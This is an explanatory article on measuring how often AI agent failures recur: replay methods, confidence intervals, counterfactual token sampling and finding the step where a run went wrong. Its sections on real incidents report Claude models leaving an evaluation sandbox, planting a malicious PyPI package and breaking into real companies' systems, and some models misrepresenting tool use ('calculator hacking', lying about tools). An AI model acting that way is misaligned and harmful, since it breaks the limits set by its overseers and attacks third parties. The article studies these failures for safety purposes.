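With the declared settings, the agreement rate is 59%, 93% or 99%, depending on the check. Most of the difference comes from login tokens, the strings an app issues to show that someone has logged in. Their expiry times were partly random, so the printed text differed in 25 runs. Of those, 24 still ended with the right database and verdict, and the other ran out of time. Four more runs printed the right text but left different data in the database, including different password-reset codes.

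Changes in the printed text could matter when replaying a live agent, because the agent could respond to them. Liu and Lu were repeating recorded code, which can't respond to what it reads.

Two restored states can pass every check and still lead to different results later. In one run, both restorations matched the original on output, database and verdict. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out and tried to use the first login token again. The token still worked in the restoration that used the declared settings, and the program created a playlist. The app rejected the token in the other restoration, which reset the generator before every step. The resets had made every login produce the same token, so logging out cancelled the first token too. The restoration with the declared settings had produced 20 different tokens, and logging out cancelled only the latest. None of the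 earlier checks covered the list of cancelled tokens.

The grading program can also interfere with saving the state. In ten of the 68 matching runs, it switched AppWorld to another copy of some of the data, so a database saved after grading no longer matched the original. Engineers should save the state before grading it.

These results come from one old version of AppWorld. Liu and Lu also repeated 12 runs from another benchmark, BFCL, and found no differences, so the size of the problem probably varies a lot between environments.

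### Two standards for a replay

A replay can aim to reproduce the original run's actions and results in the same order, or it can aim to reproduce the distribution of outcomes. In the second case, individual runs differ, but failures should be as common as they would have been from the original state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask researchers to state which aim their conclusions require and to report a measured agreement rate for that aim.

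To work out what would have happened in this particular run if the customer had typed the question mark, the engineers need to meet the stricter standard of a step-by-step repeat and make an assumption about how the randomness carries over. Such a repeat may be impossible with the shop's rented model, but the engineers don't need one to estimate how often the incident would recur, because reproducing the distribution of outcomes is enough.

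To repeat one run exactly, the engineers restore the position of every random number stream, but to estimate a recurrence rate, they should give each replay fresh random numbers. If 200 replays draw simulated payment failures from the same position in one stream, they can all get the same pattern of successes and failures, and the estimated rate will look more certain than it is.

It takes many runs to show that two distributions match. Suppose the true refund rate is 40% for both live and restored conversations, and the engineers run 200 of each. The standard error of the difference is

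√(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 200) ≈ 4.9 percentage points

so the 95% interval extends almost 10 points either way. For an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp designed but have not run, they estimate that showing agreement to within 5 points would take the equivalent of about 1,500 independent pairs.

The incident supplies only one live outcome, which can't show how often each outcome would occur, so the engineers can test their restoration method on new conversations. They would save each conversation partway through, let the original continue, run a restored copy alongside it, and compare how often the originals and the copies end in a refund. No measured agreement rate is reported for any of the earlier replay methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed, including those that look for the step where a run went wrong.

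### What nobody can restore

In the Claude Mythos 5 incident, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's simulated network and retrieve a secret. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

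An investigator who repeated this with the real tools would be attacking the same companies again. Even with their permission, the result would be different, because PyPI and the security companies now know about the attack.

Earlier runs can also leave traces that affect later ones. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. The model was doing a "capture the flag" (CTF) exercise, and in the company's system it found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI runs had created. To restore the third run, for example, an investigator would need the company's database as the first two runs had left it.

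When a replay departs from the original run, the record doesn't include people's reactions to the new events. In the original run, the shop's agent never asked the customer, "Who agreed to the refund?" If it asks in a replay, the engineers have to invent the answer. An honest customer would explain that the refund was only a request, while a dishonest one might name an employee, and the agent's next move could depend on which answer the engineers choose.

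The model itself may also be gone. In the Hugging Face case, METR had no access to the withdrawn model behind most of the activity. Testing a successor can help show whether the problem persists, but its recurrence rate should not be taken as the original model's.

### Simulated surroundings

When the original environment is unavailable, investigators can have a language model simulate it. Anthropic didn't need to do this when it resampled only the next action, because everything the model saw came from the record. When it let a replay continue for several actions, another Claude model wrote the results of the tool calls. Anthropic acknowledges that these simulated results can't perfectly reproduce the original environment and may lead to unrepresentative behaviour.

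Another drawback of starting in the middle of a record is that the history may already contain harmful actions, and the model may just continue with similar ones. Such a replay measures how often the model continues an attack, which can be much more often than it would start one.

Anthropic also built imitations that start from the beginning of an incident. In one, an automated auditor simulates the internet and gives the model an exercise that it can solve only by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into another company's system. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. Anthropic expects these rates to be higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour.

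The models also often recognised the simulation. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated everything around it as simulated in its written reasoning. In the rest, it accepted that the computer systems were real but described the people or companies it met as bots or actors. The two newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was a simulation. Some clues may have been easy to spot because the auditor is a language model, and the messages it writes as a human can read like a model's.

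Mythos 5 had also called its surroundings a simulation during the original incident, which was a serious error because they were real. The same statement is a correct inference in the imitation, but an investigator who counts harmful actions will treat both runs alike.

A formula helps to separate the two parts of the problem:

rate of harm = q × h₁ + (1 − q) × h₂

where q is the share of runs in which the model decides that its surroundings are fake, h₁ the rate of harm in those runs, and h₂ the rate in the others. In Anthropic's imitation, h₂ was zero for the two newer models. Their rate of harm in the real world would then depend on how often they mistake real surroundings for fake ones, and the imitation can't measure that. It does provide some information about h₁. The newer models decided less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, and even when they did, they were less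 likely to cause severe harm. So the improvement is not just a matter of their being harder to fool, or easier.

All of this relies on what the models write about their beliefs, and Anthropic suspects that Mythos 5 sometimes reached the convenient conclusion because that let it continue the task. In other settings, suspecting a test could instead make a model behave better. The shop can avoid much of this problem by using real messages and a copy of its real database, and inventing only the replies it lacks.

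### Who can run the models

Most of this work requires the model, the harness and the records, which usually only the company whose model caused the incident has. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident. METR asked for permission to search the training data for similar cases, and suggested that the most thorough investigations could test what happens when a developer removes parts of that data. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

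In September, Anthropic announced that METR would independently investigate its four incidents. The agreement gives METR transcripts from during and outside the period of the incidents, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with the investigators. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. Anthropic's summary of the terms does not mention running the models.

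Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of runs with internet access. In August, before the inquiry began, its staff found these runs while assembling records for METR, and discovered the fourth incident among them.

Being able to run the models matters because reading the transcripts alone had misled Anthropic. In July, it described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures because the models regularly referred to the internet as a simulation in their reasoning. After reading more closely, running replays and examining the models' internals, it concluded that the reasoning was biased and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check its reading of that incident, but an outsider would also need to run Mythos 5 from the same points to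 check the replays.

Anthropic widened METR's access in October. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, describes the purpose as safety reviews, which is broader than investigating the four incidents. One METR review that month, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), relied only on the company's internal report because the engagement began before the announcement.

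Access to evidence doesn't guarantee the right to publish it. Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information, and it used a similar right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but the redactions removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers of a replay study would need at least the restored instructions, the sampling settings, the definition of failure and the agreement rate to judge whether its recurrence rate applies to the original incident.

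## Varying the seed: how much of the outcome was chance

Once the shop's engineers have a restored conversation they trust, the simplest experiment is to change only the seed. Suppose they replay the grinder conversation 200 times and the agent sends the wrong refund in 3 of the replays. The estimated recurrence rate is 1.5%. Another 200 replays might easily produce one wrong refund or five, so the engineers need a range as well as an estimate.

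The textbook range is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here that runs from −0.2% to 3.2%, and a negative rate is impossible. The Wilson interval, which Shah's replay software attaches to its rates, avoids the problem by taking the standard error from each candidate rate in turn and keeping the candidates that fit the count. If p̂ is the estimate, n the number of replays and z = 1.96, its two ends are

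[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With 3 refunds in 200 replays, the 95% interval for the refund rate runs from about 0.5% to 4.3%. The upper bound is more than eight times the lower bound, which is typical when a count is this small.

### From one conversation to a month of traffic

If the shop has 10,000 similar conversations a month, a rate of 1.5% means about 150 wrong refunds a month, or $21,000 if each is as large as the grinder refund. The interval for the rate gives a range of about 50 to 430 wrong refunds.

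Let p be the chance of a wrong refund in one conversation. The chance that a conversation goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that N independent conversations all go well is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one wrong refund is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Rate per conversation | 1 conversation | 100 conversations | 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.5% | 78% | over 99.99% |
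| 0.5% | 0.5% | 39% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

So a failure that is unlikely in any one run can be almost certain to happen somewhere in a deployment. Nobody could predict which customers would get a wrong refund, but at a rate of 1.5% the monthly total would usually fall between about 125 and 175. Even if a post-mortem is right to call the grinder refund a fluke in that conversation, the shop may still have a steady monthly loss from wrong refunds.

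The last cell of the table is 63%, not 100%, because an average of one failure a month means some months would have two or three and others none. The chance of at least one failure is easy to confuse with the expected number of failures. A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats them as equal for a model that answers a million queries a day and fails once in a million. Such a model would average one failure a day, but about 37% of days would have none.

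This calculation depends heavily on the conversations being similar. The engineers replayed one message 200 times, but other customers will word their requests differently. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. To forecast a month's refunds, the engineers would do better to replay 200 different conversations once each than one conversation 200 times. Anthropic ran into the same limit when it stopped the Claude Mythos 5 run at various points to question the model. It noted that more answers from the same points would add little precision, because the answers were highly correlated.

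### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose the engineers add a compulsory date check, run 300 replays and see no wrong refunds. The true rate could still be 1%, because an agent with that rate would get through 300 replays without a failure about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). In general, the highest rate that n clean replays leave open at the 95% level is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

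Statisticians call this the rule of three. At a rate of 1%, the shop would still issue 100 wrong refunds a month. The engineers would need 30,000 clean replays to bring the upper limit down to 1 in 10,000.

Comparing two small rates is also expensive. Say the agent sends a wrong refund in 2% of conversations, and a new instruction halves that to 1%. With 200 replays of each version, the engineers should expect about four refunds and two. Roughly one time in four, the improved version would do no better than the old one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, each version needs about

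n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

replays, which comes to 2,300, or 4,600 in total. By the same formula, 30 of each are enough to tell 40% from 10%, while telling 0.2% from 0.1% takes more than 23,000 of each. A small team can therefore find a change that removes most of a frequent failure, but it will often be unable to tell whether a fix for a rare one worked.

### Six runs in 141,006

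Reports of real incidents seldom include a count of the runs that went well, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) does. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, the company searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet and found six in which the model had broken into real organisations' systems. That is about one run in 23,500, with a Wilson interval from one in 51,000 to one in 11,000.

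The interval is too narrow because the six runs were not independent. Four were attempts at the same exercise, whose fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company. Counting three incidents instead of six runs gives a rate of one in 47,000 and widens the interval to between one in 138,000 and one in 16,000.

Knowing how many times Claude Opus 4.7 attempted that exercise would help show how much luck was involved. Four attacks on the real company in five runs would mean that the matching name misled the model almost every time, while four in 4,000 would mean that the attacks were rare accidents. The July report gives only the total for all exercises, which isn't enough to work out the rate for this one.

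Both numbers in the fraction later proved incomplete. The fourth incident, which the search had missed, brought the count to seven runs. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had picked out for signs of internet access. The model found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Dividing seven by 481 million gives one in 69 million, which makes the behaviour look almost 3,000 times rarer than the July figures do. But the larger total includes training runs, subagent logs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking, so the rate it gives is of little use to someone about to run a hacking exercise. Even the July rate of one in 23,500 is uncomfortable for that person, because evaluators run such exercises many thousands of times, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and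 security efforts* (2026). At that rate, the chance of at least one break-in is 35% over 10,000 runs and 88% over 50,000.

The fourth incident had gone unnoticed since January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that almost no other developer could search on this scale. A company that reports no such incidents may not have searched for them.

### Why a chosen incident looks milder on replay

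The engineers are replaying the grinder conversation because it went wrong, and that choice affects what they will find. Suppose the agent has a 0.5% chance of sending a wrong refund in each of 9,900 of the month's 10,000 conversations, and a 40% chance in each of the other 100, where the message is badly worded. That would produce about 50 wrong refunds from the ordinary conversations and 40 from the badly worded ones. An incident picked at random from these 90 would more likely than not come from an ordinary conversation, which the agent would handle correctly in 199 of 200 replays. The average recurrence rate over all 90 is about 18%.

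Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The original run failed, so a replay can only do as badly or better. After an incident, an engineer might rewrite the agent's instructions, try the conversation once and see a polite refusal. The engineer will be tempted to credit the new instructions, even if the old ones would have worked 99.5% of the time.

Incidents are still informative, because 18% is about 20 times the 0.9% average for the month's traffic. The same pattern appears in OpenAI's records, which include a set of real prompts that previously made a model misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, lists how four models of the GPT-5 series responded to them. Between 0% and 29% of the answers were unsafe, depending on the model and the type of harm. The highest figure was for harassment by GPT-5.1, which produced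 harassment in only 0.07% of its replies in ordinary use. So prompts that had once led to misbehavior did so again far more often than typical prompts, but far less than every time. Some of the fall from 100% may be due to better models rather than chance.

Choosing the worst of several failures strengthens the effect. Anthropic studied one of the four Opus 4.7 runs most closely because it contained the most aggressive actions, including the deletion of a user's account. In unchanged replays from parts of that run, the model acted against the real company 69% of the time, but in most of those cases it only read pages or data. The replays did not cover the whole run, so they can't show how often it would have ended as badly. They suggest that the attack was not just chance, though its severity may have been partly due to bad luck.

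A good outcome can also be due to chance. In the third incident, an internal research model lost contact with its target, searched for it on the internet and broke into an unrelated company's systems. Late in the run, it recognised the company as real and stopped. In July, Anthropic cited this as one reason for cautious optimism, because the model was the newest of the three and the only one to stop. When Anthropic's researchers later replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the company as real, for up to ten actions each time, it backed off in only 5.5% of replays.

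That figure could mean two very different things. If the model has an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, it will stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 400 actions 90% of the time. But if its decisions are strongly correlated, for example because it has come to believe that the target is part of the exercise, a model that doesn't stop early may never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth, but longer replays could help settle it.

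An earlier mistake in the same run depended much less on chance. After testing at length whether the internet it could reach was real, the model had wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and it did so again in 75% of replays. The replays indicate that this error was typical of the model in that situation but its later sensible decision was not, which a written account of the run alone would not show.

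### Rates too small to count

Some failures are too rare to count with a practical number of replays. Angell and colleagues measured how much a small sample misses by putting 313 harmful requests to five language models, without any tricks to get round the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always took its most likely next token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

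They then estimated the small probabilities with far fewer samples, using a method called importance sampling. First they make an altered copy of the model that fails more often, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. They sample answers from the copy and weight each failure by how much less likely the original model was to write the same text:

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

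Here k is the number of samples, p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities of answer xᵢ under the original and the altered model, and h(xᵢ) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose an altered shop agent sends the wrong refund in 100 of 200 runs, and each of those 100 runs is 500 times less likely under the original agent. The original agent's estimated failure rate is then 100/500 divided by 200, or 0.1%. At that rate, 200 ordinary replays of the original agent would have an 82% chance of producing no wrong refunds.

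In the researchers' tests, the method matched brute-force counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internals, so the shop could not use it on a rented model. The altered copy also has to fail in the same ways as the original, or the estimate will depend on a few answers with very large weights. That risk grows with the length of the text because the ratio is a product over every token, and an agent's trajectory can be much longer than the single answers in these tests.

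Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study another kind of rare failure, one that hardly any messages trigger. A test set of 1,000 messages may not include any that do. They sample many answers to each test message and record how often the behaviour appears. They then measure how the highest probability found for any message grows as the number of messages increases, and extend that trend to larger numbers of messages.

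The trend is a straight line when −ln(−ln p) is plotted for each probability p against the logarithm of the number of messages, so −ln p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in messages. Suppose the worst of 100 messages to the shop leads to a wrong refund 0.1% of the time, and the worst of 1,000 does so 1% of the time. Then −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, which is two thirds of its earlier value. Multiplying by two thirds again gives 3.1, so the worst of 10,000 messages should lead to a wrong refund about 4.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%.

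Once the engineers have a probability pᵢ for each message, they can also replace the single rate in the earlier formula and calculate the chance of at least one failure as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N)

This can be close to 1 even when no message is dangerous by itself. In one set of tests, Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests was too low 72% of the time. An error of up to ten times is large, but developers can still use the forecast to anticipate a failure that has not yet appeared in testing.

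The line is fitted to only the ten highest probabilities in the test set, so a few unusual messages can change its slope. The researchers also drew the test and deployment messages from the same source. If the shop starts selling to customers who write in another language, the old messages may be a poor guide to the new worst case.

### Replaying ordinary conversations

OpenAI avoids the bias in choosing incidents by replaying conversations whether or not anything went wrong. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes the method. Researchers take a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message. A new model then writes the next reply. Other models check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers use the resulting rates to forecast how often the new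 model will misbehave after release. They tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. Some forecasts were much worse. The table shows four of Williams and colleagues' forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
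|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Calculator hacking means using a web browser tool to do sums while presenting this to the user as a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and it predicted a fall when the rate rose. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. But they were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. The researchers revised the forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results.

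To find the source of the errors, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the model and messages were the same, any large gap between the replayed and real rates had to come from the replay setup. The setup accounted for most of the biggest errors. With a perfect setup, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An investigator who gets a low recurrence rate should therefore suspect the replay setup before concluding that the incident was bad luck.

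The models rarely treated the replays as tests. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of the replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of the real ones and almost all of the traditional tests. Agents are harder to replay realistically. To replay 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI staff, the researchers had a language model simulate the tools' responses. Another model, shown pairs of real and simulated runs and asked to pick the real one, at first chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, after the simulator received the original run, the code as it was at the time, past tool results and read-only access to live services.

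This method still misses very rare failures, and OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues set a stricter standard for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for. They assumed that their audit would detect any new type that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies, and allowed for up to ten such types. Under those assumptions, finding no new types rules out any more common than about 1 in 35,000. The rule of three would give a limit of 1 in 233,000, but only for a single known failure that the checker always detects.

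Outsiders can do a less accurate version. With 100,000 public conversations from the WildChat collection, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. The shop has an advantage over outsiders because it owns its customers' messages and could replay a random sample of them before every change to its agent.

### Keeping the original draws

All these rates come from fresh random draws. To ask whether this particular refund would still have gone out if the message had included a question mark, the engineers have to keep the original draws and change only the message. The usual method is the Gumbel-max model, which Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed for counterfactual questions in 2019. Ravfogel and colleagues apply it to text, as does *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*.

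In this model, the token with the highest sum of score and noise is chosen, and the noise stays the same when the message changes. Each token has the same probability as under ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1.

In the earlier example, 40% of replays end in a refund with the original message and 10% with the question mark. Suppose the decision depends on one token, "refund" or "refuse". With the original message, "refuse" has the higher score by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The agent chose "refund", so the noise must have raised the score of "refund" relative to "refuse" by more than 0.41. With the question mark, the gap grows to ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, and the refund goes out only if the noise raises the relative score by more than that. This happens in 10% of all runs, a quarter of the 40% that end in a refund with the original message.

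Resampling with the question mark therefore gives a refund rate of 10%, while the strict counterfactual gives this refund a 25% chance of going out anyway. Both figures are correct, but the first covers all possible random draws, while the second covers only runs that originally ended in a refund, whose draws probably favoured one. If the agent had originally refused, the model implies that adding the question mark would never have produced a refund. Averaging over both kinds of run gives 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 0% = 10%, which matches the resampled rate.

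The shop should use the 10% to decide whether a web form that adds question marks is worth building, because future customers' outcomes will depend on new random draws. The 25% matters only for assigning responsibility for the original $140, and it depends on the assumption about the noise. If the draws before and after the change were independent, the counterfactual figure would also be 10%.

Many sets of noise values could have produced the logged text, so even a strict counterfactual may yield a range of texts instead of one.

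When a replay reuses the same random draws, the results become harder to interpret as an agent's run goes on. With the question mark, the agent might begin by looking up the delivery date instead of the refund policy. From then on, the noise that helped choose between "refund" and "refuse" in the original run may instead help choose between two ways of writing a date. Shah considers sharing random draws between replays to isolate the effect of a single step, but leaves it for later work because it is hard to do once the contexts have diverged.

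## Finding the step at which a run went wrong

Replaying a whole conversation shows how often an agent fails, but not where in the run the failure begins. Engineers need to know this because they will usually put the fix there. The grinder refund took only a few steps, but the failed runs that Canale and Soulis collected averaged 66 steps, and the longest took 152.

The method that takes the least compute is to give the record of the run to another language model and ask which step went wrong. Rerunning the agent from different points takes far more, but it can show that the model's answer is wrong.

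### Reading the record

To measure how well models read these records, researchers need failed runs in which someone has already marked the decisive step. The best-known collection is Who&When (2025), which contains failed runs by teams of agents. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on it is 14.2%, which means the model blamed the wrong step in about six runs out of seven.

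Newer systems are better at finding the step at which a run went wrong. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that turns the agent's rules and tool descriptions into checks, applies them at every step and gives a model the list of violations as evidence. In one run, a shop's agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx recounted the options in the tool's response and found that the number was wrong.

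The researchers tested it on 170 failed runs. They had spent 62.5 hours marking, in each run, the first failure from which the agent never recovered. The table shows how often each method picked exactly the step they had marked.

| Type of run | Median number of steps | Model reading the record | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud service troubleshooting | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
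| Web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier collections | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75% over the method from Who&When. The improvement over a model that simply reads the record is between 2 and 13 percentage points, a slight overstatement because the last column gives the best of several versions for each type of run. The troubleshooting scores are high in large part because the runs are short, since a random guess among three steps would be right a third of the time. The cheaper version of AgentRx costs $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the model alone.

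AgentRx picked the wrong step in one of the web tasks. The agent in charge had wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and based its plan on that, but AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agent much later, at step 51. The block was a consequence of the earlier error. Long runs contain many failures that can be mistaken for the original error. The 44 web and file runs contained 295 failures in total, and most runs had at least two.

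The marked answers are also open to dispute. Barke and colleagues found a run in Who&When where the agents recovered from the marked failure by switching to another tool. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path.

*Who&When Pro*, a larger 2026 successor, replaces this kind of judgment with an experiment. It replays a successful run exactly up to some step, inserts an error and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only the runs that the error causes to fail. This has produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause.

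But an inserted error can leave traces that a natural one would not. In one text-game agent's runs, the insertion left no written reasoning after the faulty step. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) shows that picking the last step with any reasoning therefore finds the error 99.7% of the time, without any understanding of the game. In another benchmark, a simple classifier that processed one turn at a time matched GPT-4.1 overall only because it did better on inserted errors. It did worse on natural failures, which are the ones investigators have to explain.

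### When the last step is always the answer

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that an even simpler trick, always naming the last step, was right 67% to 96% of the time in some collections of natural failures. The paper proposes that researchers subtract the score of the best such rule from every reported accuracy. Several published systems keep a clear advantage after this correction, but on runs where the agent gave up, none of the tested methods did better than the rule.

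They traced the problem to the labels by replaying 596 failed customer-service runs. For each run, they carried out the correct actions on a fresh database to get the state the agent should have reached. They then looked for the agent's earliest change after which the correct actions could no longer lead to that state. Only 66 of the 596 runs, or 11.1%, contained such a change. In the others, the agent stopped before finishing and could still have succeeded if it had continued. By convention, these runs are labeled at the point where the agent stopped, which is near the end.

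The last-step rule did little better than chance on the 66 runs with a verified step. The share of failures with such a step ranged from about 2% in retail tasks to nearly 40% in airline tasks. Asking for "the step where it went wrong" assumes that there is one, but replay could not confirm one for most of these failures.

The agent can't undo the grinder refund, because the money has gone. But it may have decided to make the payment at an earlier step. To find out when it decided, the engineers have to rerun the agent from earlier steps and see whether it decides differently.

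### Redrawing one step at a time

Shah's software, Causal Agent Replay, does this for each step k of a recorded run:

1. It restores what the agent had in front of it just before step k, with all the earlier actions as recorded.
2. It has the same model choose step k again, with nothing else changed.
3. It lets the agent continue to the end, and repeats the whole procedure K times.
4. It compares the share of bad outcomes with the original run, which ended badly.

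If b of the K replays end badly, the estimated effect of redrawing step k is

effect = 1 − b/K

Suppose the agent in the grinder case wrote itself a note, "refund already agreed", before it sent the money. The results might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Step redrawn | Replays that end in a refund | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 40% | 60 points |
| 2. Open the refund policy | 40% | 60 points |
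| 3. Write "refund already agreed" | 40% | 60 points |
| 4. Send $140 | 98% | 2 points |
| 5. Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 points |

Looking up the order (step 1) seems to matter as much as writing the note (step 3), although the agent would look up the order in any case. This is because a replay from step 1 also generates every later step again. In 60% of these replays the agent doesn't write the note at step 3 and the customer gets no refund, so a change at step 3 looks like an effect of step 1.

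A result from Canale and Soulis may show the same effect. They selected failures in which an unchanged replay from just before the agent's first irreversible action succeeded 3.5% of the time on average. When they restarted the same runs from a random step and repeated the agent's own action, 27.7% succeeded. A likely explanation is that many of the random steps came earlier, while the agent was still gathering information, so it had another chance to find what it had missed. Some of the difference may be regression to the mean, because the researchers selected the runs for their low success rate.

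Shah's solution is to choose the last step whose effect is distinguishable from zero. A new decision can save the run up to and including that step, but not after it. In the table, steps 1 to 3 all have large effects, so the answer should be step 3, the note. Shah tested the rule on a simulated three-step process in which the middle step determined the outcome, and it correctly picked that step.

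But whether an effect is distinguishable from zero depends on the number of replays. Redrawing step 4 has a small but real effect, preventing the refund 2% of the time, perhaps because the agent occasionally checks the delivery date before paying. Shah's software computes a bootstrap interval for each effect by repeatedly resampling the K outcomes. The usual 95% interval excludes zero only if about four or more replays end well. With 20 replays of step 4, that will almost never happen, and the rule gives step 3. With 1,000 replays, about 20 will end well, and the rule gives step 4. With 200, the rule gives step 4 about 57% of the time and step 3 otherwise, so two teams that each run 200 replays could easily disagree.

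More replays therefore push the answer later in the run, toward steps that hardly matter. The engineers can prevent this by deciding beforehand how large an effect has to be to count, say 10 percentage points. They can also look for the largest jump between neighbouring steps. In the table, the refund rate jumps from 40% to 98% once the note is in place, which is visible with 20 replays as well as with 1,000.

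Replaying from every step takes a lot of compute when the run is long. At 200 replays per step, a run of 66 steps needs 13,200 continuations. Replaying from every tenth step first, and then from the steps around the biggest jump in the rate, would avoid most of them, but it could miss a place where the rate rises and soon falls again.

### Which step counts

These methods also look for different things. Applied to the grinder refund, four definitions in use lead to three different answers.

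| Definition of the decisive step | Used in | Answer for the grinder refund |
|---|---|---|
| The earliest step whose correction alone would change the outcome | Who&When | Step 1, if handing the case to an employee counts as a correction |
| The first failure from which the agent never recovers | AgentRx | Step 3, because the agent misread the message |
| The first change that puts the goal out of reach | Naagarajan and Streif | Step 4, because the money has gone |
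| The last step at which a new decision can still save the run | Shah | Step 3 or 4, depending on the number of replays |

The fix depends on the answer. The shop could send such messages to an employee, teach the agent to look for a recorded approval, or add a check before the payment. A low score on a benchmark can mean that a model misinterpreted the run, or that it used a different definition of the step at which the run went wrong.

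### When two steps share the blame

Some failures require more than one mistake. Suppose the agent sends a wrong refund only if it misreads the message as an approval and later skips the delivery date check, as it did in the original run. When the engineers let it decide again, it makes each mistake 30% of the time, independently of the other.

| Mistakes kept from the original run | Refund rate when the agent decides the rest again |
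|---|---|
| Both | 100% |
| Only the misreading | 30% |
| Only the skipped check | 30% |
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% |

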